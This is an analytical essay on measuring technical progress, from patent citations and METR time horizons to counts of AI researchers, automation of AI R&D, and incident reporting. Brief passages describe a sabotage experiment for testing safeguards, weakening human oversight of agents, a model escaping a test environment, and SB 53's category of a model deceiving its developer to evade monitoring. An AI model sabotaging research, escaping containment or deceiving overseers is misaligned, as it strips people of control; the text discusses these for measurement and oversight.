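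Some of the best evidence on the value of patents came from European countries where owners must pay regular fees to keep a patent in force. Most owners let their patents lapse before the full term, presumably because the patents were no longer worth the fee, while a small minority of patents were worth a great deal. Because values vary this much, a firm with 200 trivial patents can easily outrank a firm with one patent on an important drug when firms are ranked by patent count.

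Griliches still considered patents a unique resource for studying technical change. Patent records go back a long way and describe each invention in detail. Patent counts are probably most reliable within one industry over a few years, when the propensity to patent has had little time to change.

### Citations as a repair

When a new patent builds on an older one, it usually cites it. Manuel Trajtenberg, in *A Penny for Your Quotes* (1990), used these citations to give important patents more weight. Each patent counts once for itself and once more for every later patent that cites it, so the weighted count is

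W = Σ (1 + cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the number of citations to patent i. A firm with ten patents that nobody cites scores 10. A firm with two patents that collect 12 citations each scores 26.

Trajtenberg tested the method on CT scanners, X-ray machines that image the body in slices. Simple patent counts rose and fell with firms' R&D spending, so they mostly reflected effort. The weighted counts matched separate estimates of how much the improved scanners benefited their users. This is good evidence for the method, but it comes from one product whose benefits were unusually easy to estimate.

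Weighting patents by citations only addresses differences in their value. An invention that a firm keeps secret has no patent to cite. Citations also take years to accumulate. Patent examiners add many of them, so a citation doesn't always mean the inventor learned anything from the earlier patent.

Analysts of scientific papers have the same problem and use much the same remedy. They also have to allow for differences between fields, because a biologist typically cites many more papers than a mathematician. They usually divide a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. If mathematics papers average 5 citations and biology papers average 40, a mathematics paper with 10 citations scores 2 and a biology paper with 20 scores 0.5. The scores depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries between fields. Citations also show only that other scientists used or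 noticed a paper, and they may cite it because it's wrong.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Benchmarks, too, cover some kinds of work better than others. Designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, so many benchmarks test programming and mathematics. Developers can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, in which training software rewards a model for each correct answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose quality is harder to check. Scores go up partly because developers have moved their effort towards what tests record, much as patent counts go up when inventors become more likely to patent their inventions.

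Designers also choose tasks by difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, point out that the makers of two well-known benchmarks, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, tested their questions on the best models of the time and kept those the models did badly on. This biased the comparison with humans from the start.

The value of a point on a benchmark is even harder to judge. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts an autopilot with a system that makes scientific discoveries. An autopilot that works 99 per cent of the time is useless, so all the value lies in the last fraction of a per cent, whereas a system that makes a breakthrough in one attempt out of a hundred could transform science. Many dangerous capabilities are more like the second case. A model that can break into one network in twenty would get a score of 5 per cent, which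 looks like failure, but it is already a serious threat if it can cheaply try thousands.

A high score also does not guarantee success in real use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. Conversely, Lewis argues that AI agents have already changed how programmers work, yet coding benchmarks showed no unusual jump when that happened.

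### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR's time horizon is an attempt to give benchmark results a unit that means something outside the test. The method works like this:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the model has to pick the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. A much longer one is to speed up a financial program by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes about eight hours.
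2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, try the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. If it has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate.
3. The AI model tries each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
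5. The time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's time horizon.

A note by Alexander Barry for METR (2026) gives the equation of the curve. In a slightly rearranged form it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of β.

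Suppose a model passes 80 per cent of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of its attempts at four-hour tasks. The odds of success are 4 to 1 in one case and 1 to 4 in the other, so even odds lie halfway between on the logarithmic scale. Halfway between 15 and 240 minutes on that scale is √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. The horizon is therefore one hour, even though no task in the example took an hour. The slope β comes out at 1, and the curve then predicts the following:

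| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6% |

The same curve gives an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50 per cent ones. They also found that the 50 per cent horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

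The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a human takes to do the task, though people often think it means the model can work alone for an hour. Models are usually several times faster than humans on tasks they can do. The humans are also newcomers to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers to fix the same problems in its code. So a model with an eight-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that would take a new contractor eight hours, and an experienced employee might finish some of those in under two hours.

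### What a 50 per cent chance means

A success rate of 50 per cent could mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who can keep trying. With an even chance on every task, five independent attempts at a task will succeed at least once 97 per cent of the time, whereas a model that can only ever solve half the tasks will still solve only half of them after five attempts at each.

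Real models are somewhere in between. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. If attempts were independent, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all passes or all fails, but 83 per cent were.

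The curve alone does not distinguish these cases. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) similarly points out that the time-horizon curve does not determine whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task, but that data from repeated attempts at the same task can help settle this. METR already publishes the results of individual runs, so a warning system could report, alongside the time horizon, how often a model succeeds at least once in, say, ten tries.

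### How firm the numbers are

By early 2026 the estimates for the best models had become very rough. In January Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

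The main cause was a shortage of long tasks. METR's January release had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed humans on only five of them. A few tasks could therefore change the result a lot. When Barry removed the tasks that were publicly available online, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from about 12 hours to a little over seven, almost entirely because the removed tasks included a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those problems.

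Barry also found that the method can lower a model's horizon when its performance improves. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks flatten the logistic curve, and a flatter curve can cross the 50 per cent line later. This flaw is fairly small compared with the width of the confidence interval.

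The growth rate is much more stable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times to allow for failed attempts, small samples and guesswork. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate, but an error that grew with task length would. This could happen if, for instance, METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check that.

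Nguyen and Fithian tested another possible source of error, METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, fitted to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. It is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same space on METR's chart.

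The correction mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, so this error explains little of the recent measured progress. But METR's old tasks stop at about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the relationship between human time and AI difficulty stays roughly straight beyond that. There could be another flat stretch, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI, and scores would then rise quickly without models having become much more capable.

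### The November 2026 update

METR introduced a new set of tasks to address the shortage of long ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon of the best models is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold for the seven-month doubling in the original paper.

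The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. A verdict from a few staff members is less reliable than automatic marking, but a computer can't mark tasks that need judgement.

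Judgement matters for AI R&D automation, one of the capabilities METR most wants to track, because researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running. A model with a one-week time horizon on well-defined tasks might speed up research greatly while humans still choose the direction. Its judgement might also improve without anyone noticing, because few tests measure it.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. Thomas Kwa, in a list of limitations written for METR (2026), reported that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a popular collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It found horizons useful for ranking models but advised reading them as summaries of one benchmark.

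Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between benchmark results and real work, even in the companies' own research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR-style horizons at 80 per cent success, extrapolated from other benchmark scores, with figures OpenAI and Google had published about real internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

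Naam concludes that influential forecasts are badly wrong, which may be too strong. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, real work would reach a given horizon about 18 months after the benchmark did, and a warning that early is valuable. But the gap may not be constant. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had predicted. If that is right, the benchmark would give more than 18 months' notice, but nobody could say how much more.

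### Whether capability has a scale

Lewis argues that even if the human times were accurate, no measure of AI capability would have equal intervals, as temperature does. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we can't conclude that they are 50 per cent better. AI scores can likewise rank models but cannot show how large the differences between them are, which we would need to know to claim that progress is exponential or slowing down.

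Lewis argues that time horizons don't avoid the problem, because an hour of human time is not a fixed amount of capability, even though it is a fixed length of time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain between those two versions would be bigger than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which is absurd.

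Lewis suggests that the exponential curve reflects human performance as much as AI progress. As problems get steadily harder, the time a person needs tends to multiply. If each step up in difficulty doubles the human time, and AI models climb one step every four months, their horizon will double every four months even though they climb the steps at a constant rate.

Nguyen and Fithian's results partly support this. Their statistical model gives each AI model an ability score, based on its odds of success across all the tasks. After rescaling, the scores almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's horizons. METR's chart, which uses a logarithmic axis, may therefore be a good graph of ability at these tasks. Lewis would answer that ability at a test's tasks isn't the same as general capability, and that the conversion between them is unknown.

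The best reply is that a forecast needs a meaningful threshold and a trend that has been regular on some scale, but not equal intervals. Seven months before Lewis's essay, Kwa wrote that the important results were the long-run trend and the date it reaches month-long tasks, and that the exact horizon of any one model mattered much less. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. It will reach 160 hours, about a month of work, in a little over seven months. Plotting the logarithm gives a straight line and the same date.

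This reply justifies forecasts but not statements such as "AI became twice as capable this year", which Lewis is right to reject. It also assumes that the trend is real. METR combined its very short tasks with longer ones from another collection, and Lewis notes that progress seems to speed up in 2024, just as models progress from the short tasks to the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement would look like an acceleration. Lewis admits that the evidence for this is far from conclusive, but if the speed-up is an artifact, a forecaster who extrapolated from the faster rate would expect dangerous capabilities too early.

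Lewis recommends asking narrower questions, such as whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, and answering them with several specific signs. This seems right for a warning system. Knowing that a model can now take over a well-defended network is much more useful to a regulator than knowing that it is 12 per cent more capable than the last one.

### Saturation

Even a well-designed benchmark becomes less useful once it is saturated, because it cannot show how far the best models exceed it. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

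ARC-AGI-3 reached that point even faster. It consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out by trial and error, without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

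The test was uninformative at the start and end of those eight months. In March nearly every model scored at the bottom of the scale, so a large improvement in the underlying ability might not have shown up. By November the top score could not rise any further. A regulator who had set an alarm at 50 per cent would have had very little time between the first visible progress and the alarm.

The perfect score also came from a setup (the software that passes information between the model and the test) adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 per cent. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, so which model scores higher depends on the setup.

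The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, but the higher score, obtained by adapting the setup to the model, is more relevant for judging danger because a criminal or a hostile government would adapt the setup too. A test of dangerous capabilities should therefore report both scores and how much work went into the adaptation.

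## Counting researchers when AI does part of the research

Statisticians counted scientists before they counted research spending, often to warn of shortages. A country can build a laboratory in a year or two, but training a physicist takes about ten, so governments want to know about a shortage well in advance. Americans warned of such shortages several times in the twentieth century, with poor results.

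### Headcounts as warnings

In 1906 Cattell published *A Statistical Study of American Men of Science*, which ranked the best thousand scientists in the country. Ten leading researchers in each of twelve sciences had ordered their colleagues by merit, and Cattell averaged their lists. Each science had a quota, from 175 places for chemists down to 20 for anthropologists. Cattell also counted where the thousand worked. Harvard had the most, about 66, followed by Columbia, where Cattell taught, with 60.

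Cattell assumed that scientists' reputation among their colleagues reflects the quality of their work. This may be roughly true at the top of the list, but the judges disagreed much more about the lower places. Because the list had a fixed number of places, it was also useless for judging whether American science was getting stronger. If one university gained ten places, other employers had to lose ten, even if all of them had hired better people than before. The directory put a star beside the chosen names, and scientists kept voting for new stars until 1943.

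In the 1950s, when Americans were worried about the Soviet Union, Nicholas DeWitt of Harvard's Russian Research Center compiled figures on Soviet education in *Soviet Professional Manpower* (1955). American officials and newspapers concluded that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers a year as the United States. They assumed that a Soviet diploma and an American degree represented similar training. DeWitt had warned that they often didn't, since many Soviet students took their courses by post or in the evening, and many others trained for very narrow specialities.

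The historian David Kaiser describes how the ratio spread without DeWitt's warnings. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and graduate fellowships, and universities trained many more physicists. Then research budgets stopped growing. At one 1971 jobs meeting, 1,053 physicists competed for 53 posts. Sputnik was real evidence of Soviet strength, but nobody could predict from counts of graduates how long American demand for more physicists would last.

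The NSF made a similar mistake in the late 1980s, when its policy analysts projected a "shortfall" of 675,000 scientists and engineers over about two decades. The number of 22-year-olds was about to fall, and the analysts assumed that roughly the same share of them would take science and engineering degrees as before. They calculated the shortfall as

S = Σ (B₀ − Bₜ),

where B₀ is the average number of these degrees per year in the mid-1980s and Bₜ is the projected number in year t. If universities awarded 200,000 degrees a year at the start and 170,000 in each of the next twenty years, the shortfall would be 20 × 30,000 = 600,000.

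This sum assumes that employers will need as many new graduates every year as universities produced in the mid-1980s, without measuring how many scientists they will want. The NSF's director still used the figure to argue for more spending on science education, and most people took "shortfall" to mean shortage. By April 1992, when a US House subcommittee held a hearing on the projection, the Cold War had ended, the economy was weak and many new PhDs could not find permanent posts. The hearing revealed that specialists, including some at the NSF, had criticised the method.

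### Demand, definitions and skill

Even a forecast that does estimate demand can easily be wrong, because a shortage is usually a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose a ministry expects its country to need 1,050,000 engineers and to have 1,000,000. If demand turns out to be 5 per cent lower, the shortage of 50,000 disappears. Shortages also raise pay, which attracts students and foreign engineers and leads some older engineers to put off retirement.

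The number of researchers a country reports also depends on how it defines a researcher. The Frascati Manual asks countries to report full-time equivalents as well as heads, so that two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. But countries have not always followed the manual's definitions. China's reported total fell from about 1.6 million researchers for 2008 to about 1.15 million for 2009 because China replaced its own definition with the OECD's narrower one.

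People counted under the same definition of a researcher still differ in skill. A degree or job title shows what training someone has had or what kind of work they do, but not how well they do it. The errors from ignoring skill may average out over a million engineers, but not over the few hundred people who might matter most at an AI company.

### Where AI researchers train and work

Most counts of AI researchers are about which country has the talent. The best-known is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It covers authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that accepts roughly a fifth to a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo looked up where these authors took their first degree and where they worked:

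| Share of top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

The 2019 figures come from a random sample of 175 papers with 675 authors. Co-authors often have similar backgrounds, so the sample is less informative than 675 unconnected people. In the worst case, where everyone on a paper had studied in the same country, the margin of error on the 29 per cent would be about 7 percentage points. The rise to 47 per cent is too large to be explained by sampling error.

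Two studies in 2025 added detail by following individual careers. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace looked again at 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had studied in China and were then working in the United States, and found 87 still there. The Hoover Institution studied more than 200 researchers named on papers from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. These findings are compatible because the United States can keep most of the Chinese researchers it attracts while China trains many others who never leave. But tracking only the movement of researchers between countries would have given little warning of DeepSeek.

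A conference sample also misses researchers whose employers no longer let them publish. These researchers often build the most capable models, so the gap is worst where a warning system most needs information. Author lists on company papers partly fill the gap, as long as the company keeps publishing them.

### Why headcounts lose their meaning

All these counts rely on a researcher doing roughly the same amount of research each year. At OpenAI that assumption failed within a few months. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026 the company's AI agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. A count of OpenAI's staff would not have shown this change.

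Adding the agents to the headcount would also be a mistake. A company with 1,000 researchers and this ratio does not have the equivalent of 4,100 researchers, because the ratio measures running time, and an agent can spend hours on something that nobody would have paid a person to do. Even when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in more than half of cases. High-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects.

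Experts disagree about where the growing use of AI in research leads. According to *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), some observers see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

A headcount is little help in measuring how much of a company's research AI does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automation could reduce the number of researchers, because fewer people can do the same work, or increase it. As long as only people can choose the direction of research, AI makes each researcher more valuable, so a company may want more of them. Headcounts are probably more useful for monitoring oversight. If a company halves its research staff while its agents do twice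 as much, each remaining person has four times as much AI work to check.

### Measuring automation inside a company

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI R&D automation and its effects. Five of them deal with how much people contribute:

| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| How staff spend their time | Less coding, more directing and checking of AI | New company priorities |
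| Headcount | Fewer researchers | Funding, job market |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Rising share | Dearer chips, bigger training runs |
| Staff surveys | Larger reported speed-ups | Novelty, changed expectations |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | AI alone does best | Choice of tasks |

For the first measure, software would record researchers' screens and sort their work into categories such as writing code, reading papers and reviewing AI output. This is much more precise than the estimates of staff time that statisticians use to split university salaries between teaching and research. But it would miss an idea that someone has on a walk, and it would not show whether ten minutes of checking was careful. Employees may also reasonably object to an employer recording everything they do.

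The share of spending that goes on compute is the easiest of the five to obtain, because companies already keep the accounts. Its formula is

compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100.

If a company spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on everything else, compute's share of spending is 75 per cent. If chip prices then halve and the company buys the same computing power, the share falls to 60 per cent, although AI does as much of the work as before. The share therefore needs a price correction, much like the one economists apply to R&D spending.

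The trials would compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together on the same tasks. If mixed teams beat AI alone, people still add something. That result is evidence that human oversight is still worth having if the trial assigns the person mainly to check the AI's work, but not if it assigns the two separate parts of the task.

Chan and colleagues admit that many of their measures record automation only after it has happened. Tests of AI on research tasks can show progress earlier, but it is hard to know how far good results will carry over to a real laboratory. Chan and colleagues also warn that research progress could stay slow while one human task limits the pace, then jump when AI takes over that task. A count of automated tasks would hardly change at that point, even though the jump is the most important change to detect.

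### AI-led research and oversight at Anthropic

Anthropic included two measures of this kind in its September 2026 disclosure: how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, and how well people can oversee and stop what AI agents do on its systems. For the first, it adopted a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The name refers to O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks. Epoch AI did the same for research at a frontier AI company and listed more than sixty tasks, each with a rating from 0 to 5:

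| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up |
| 2 | Meaningful help, while a person does most of the work |
| 3 | Large parts of the work, under close direction |
| 4 | Most of the work, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | All of it, with little or no human involvement |

AI "leads" a task when it is rated level 4 or higher. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is a matter of judgement, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Adding up the ratings is harder still, because the total depends on whether tasks are counted by number or by time. If AI leads 45 of 60 tasks, its share is 75 per cent by number, but 20 per cent by time if those 45 tasks used to take up a fifth of researchers' time. Future AI systems might also skip some tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, so the list of tasks will need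 to change.

Anthropic's compute figures for July put a rough upper limit on the share of R&D that Claude led. Safety's share of compute was twice as high in Claude-led R&D as in all R&D. If Claude had led much more than half of R&D by compute, Claude-led safety research would have used more compute than all safety research, which is impossible. So Claude's share that week was at most about half, and it could have been far lower. Its share of tasks or working time could be quite different.

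Oversight is harder to measure, because staff may intervene less either because the AI has improved or because they have stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, and interprets this as a sign that Claude's code works better. Chan and colleagues suggest an experiment to separate the two explanations, in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage research and records how often its safeguards catch the sabotage. Good results would show that the safeguards can work, but not that staff use them properly every day.

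Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so they can check such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) already drew on confidential evidence from the company.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how well Claude chooses the next step in research. It picked 129 moments when a person working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the person or the model had chosen better. The best model's choice beat the person's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The rise is more informative than the 64 per cent itself, provided the judge doesn't favour the style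 of newer models. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, the 64 per cent doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

### The dispute over fourfold productivity

In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic found a large gain plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Its engineers were also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

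*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that the claim, as first published in the model's system card, did not explain what "productivity" meant. Redwood would find the claim alarming if it meant that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's own guess, made with low confidence, was a speed-up of about 1.55 times.

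The two numbers could describe the same office. Suppose an engineer spends 40 of every 100 hours writing code, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The same work now takes 64 hours, so the engineer is about 1.56 times as fast overall, even though AI writes nearly all the code. The engineer might then use the time saved on minor jobs nobody would have bothered with before, and the amount of output would rise more than its value. Anthropic tried to exclude this effect from its poll by asking about projects that staff would have worked on anyway.

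Redwood Research also estimates what a given speed-up would do to AI progress. It assumes that two thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, and that algorithmic research speeds up less than the staff do because experiments still need compute. With the same exponent that Tadepalli uses for labour, a staff speed-up of L gives

overall progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓.

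| Staff speed-up | Algorithmic progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.3 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 times | 2.1 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times as fast | 2 times as fast |

The disagreement matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of overall progress as a danger threshold. Anthropic wrote that reaching it would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's equation requires only 5.3 times and, by Redwood's account, the AI Futures Project's model requires about eight. Redwood is unsure of its exponents, but other plausible values would not bring the answer close to 40. Either Anthropic was using a very different model of research, or its survey number did not measure the speed-up that such models use as an input.

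People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did some randomly chosen tasks with AI and others without. They believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but tasks took them 19 per cent longer with it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, refers to METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The trial is good reason to doubt the exact size of any gain Anthropic's staff report, but it isn't evidence that AI slowed them down, because the AI tools in it were much weaker than Mythos Preview.

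Trials avoid this problem but become harder to run as AI improves. METR changed the design of its follow-up in February 2026, partly because some programmers were leaving out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the measured benefit would have been too small.

Redwood Research suggests that an outside body survey staff at all the main AI companies using the same questions. Redwood considers an unbiased sample less important than hearing from employees who understand exactly what each kind of speed-up means. This is sensible when most people would misread the question, but it is close to Cattell's method of asking ten leading researchers in each science, and well-informed colleagues can easily share a mistaken opinion.

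## Counting incidents and innovations: who reports and what goes unseen

Anthropic's survey asked staff for their opinion of their own productivity. Innovation researchers often count events instead, such as product launches, and several organisations now count AI incidents in a similar way. An event enters the record only if somebody notices it and decides to report it, so these counts also depend on people's judgment, even though they look more solid than opinions.

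### Two ways to count innovations

Researchers can start from the innovations (the object approach) or from the firms that might have made them (the subject approach).

The best-known early count of innovations came from the University of Sussex. The project's archive record, *Innovations in the U.K. Since 1945*, defines a significant innovation as the successful commercial introduction of a new or improved product, process or material. Groups of experts named the significant innovations in their sectors, and the researchers checked the details with the firms where they could. The database eventually held more than 4,000 innovations.

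Pavitt, Robson and Townsend reported in 1987 that firms with fewer than 1,000 employees had produced about a third of Britain's significant innovations in the 1970s, although they did only about 3 per cent of industry's R&D. Spending figures had missed this contribution. But the count depended on which innovations the experts remembered and thought significant. A sector with better-informed experts would have seemed more innovative, and there was no record of the innovations they forgot.

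Other researchers read trade journals and record the new products they find. A count for the US Small Business Administration covered more than 100 journals and found 8,074 innovations introduced in 1982. LUSEM's *Swedish Innovations* describes Lund University's SWINNO database, which covers Sweden from 1970 to 2019. A similar Finnish database has about 3,400 innovations from 1985 to 2009.

This method doesn't need the firms' help, but it favours things that are for sale. A company with a new drill wants the journals to write about it, while one that has found a faster way to make its old drill has no new product to announce and may prefer to keep quiet. The count can also fall because a journal has closed or its editor has lost interest in a subject.

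The Community Innovation Survey takes the subject approach. Every two years, EU countries use the Oslo Manual's definitions to ask firms with at least ten employees whether they introduced a new or improved product or business process in the previous three years. The innovation must differ significantly from what the firm did before, but it need not be new to the world. A bakery that takes online orders for the first time may therefore count, as does a drug company that introduces the first vaccine against a disease. About half of the firms report some innovation activity.

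The survey picks up secret processes and small improvements that journals ignore. It also includes firms that didn't innovate, so statisticians can calculate a rate. But a firm with fifty innovations gives the same "yes" as a firm with one, and managers differ in what they consider a significant change. The answers also depend on the questionnaire. Statistics Norway found that firms reported more innovation in a separate survey than when the same questions were part of the R&D survey, perhaps because the R&D questions made respondents think of laboratories.

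### AI incidents in the news

The AI Incident Database, open to the public since 2020, resembles a trade-journal count. People submit news reports, and editors group the reports about one event under a single incident number. An incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Stanford's AI Index, which uses this database, counted 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

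The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search the world's news. The OECD separates incidents, in which an AI system leads to harm such as an injury or a breach of someone's rights, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to such harm. The two databases use different definitions and search methods, so their totals for the same year aren't comparable.

Both databases draw on news reports, so they reflect what journalists cover. A chatbot that insults a customer makes a good story, but few reporters hear about a model that gets out of a test environment inside a company. Journalists also favor new kinds of harm. The first fraud using a cloned voice was news around the world, but the ten-thousandth probably won't get an article, so the number of new entries for a type of harm could fall just as the harm becomes common.

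### What companies must report

Laws that require companies to report incidents work more like the innovation survey, because the information comes from the people who know most. California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

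The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The law firm Goodwin (2025) quotes very similar wording from the enacted law.

| Event | Condition for having to report it |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned numbers) | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm results |
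| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this | Catastrophic risk is materially higher |

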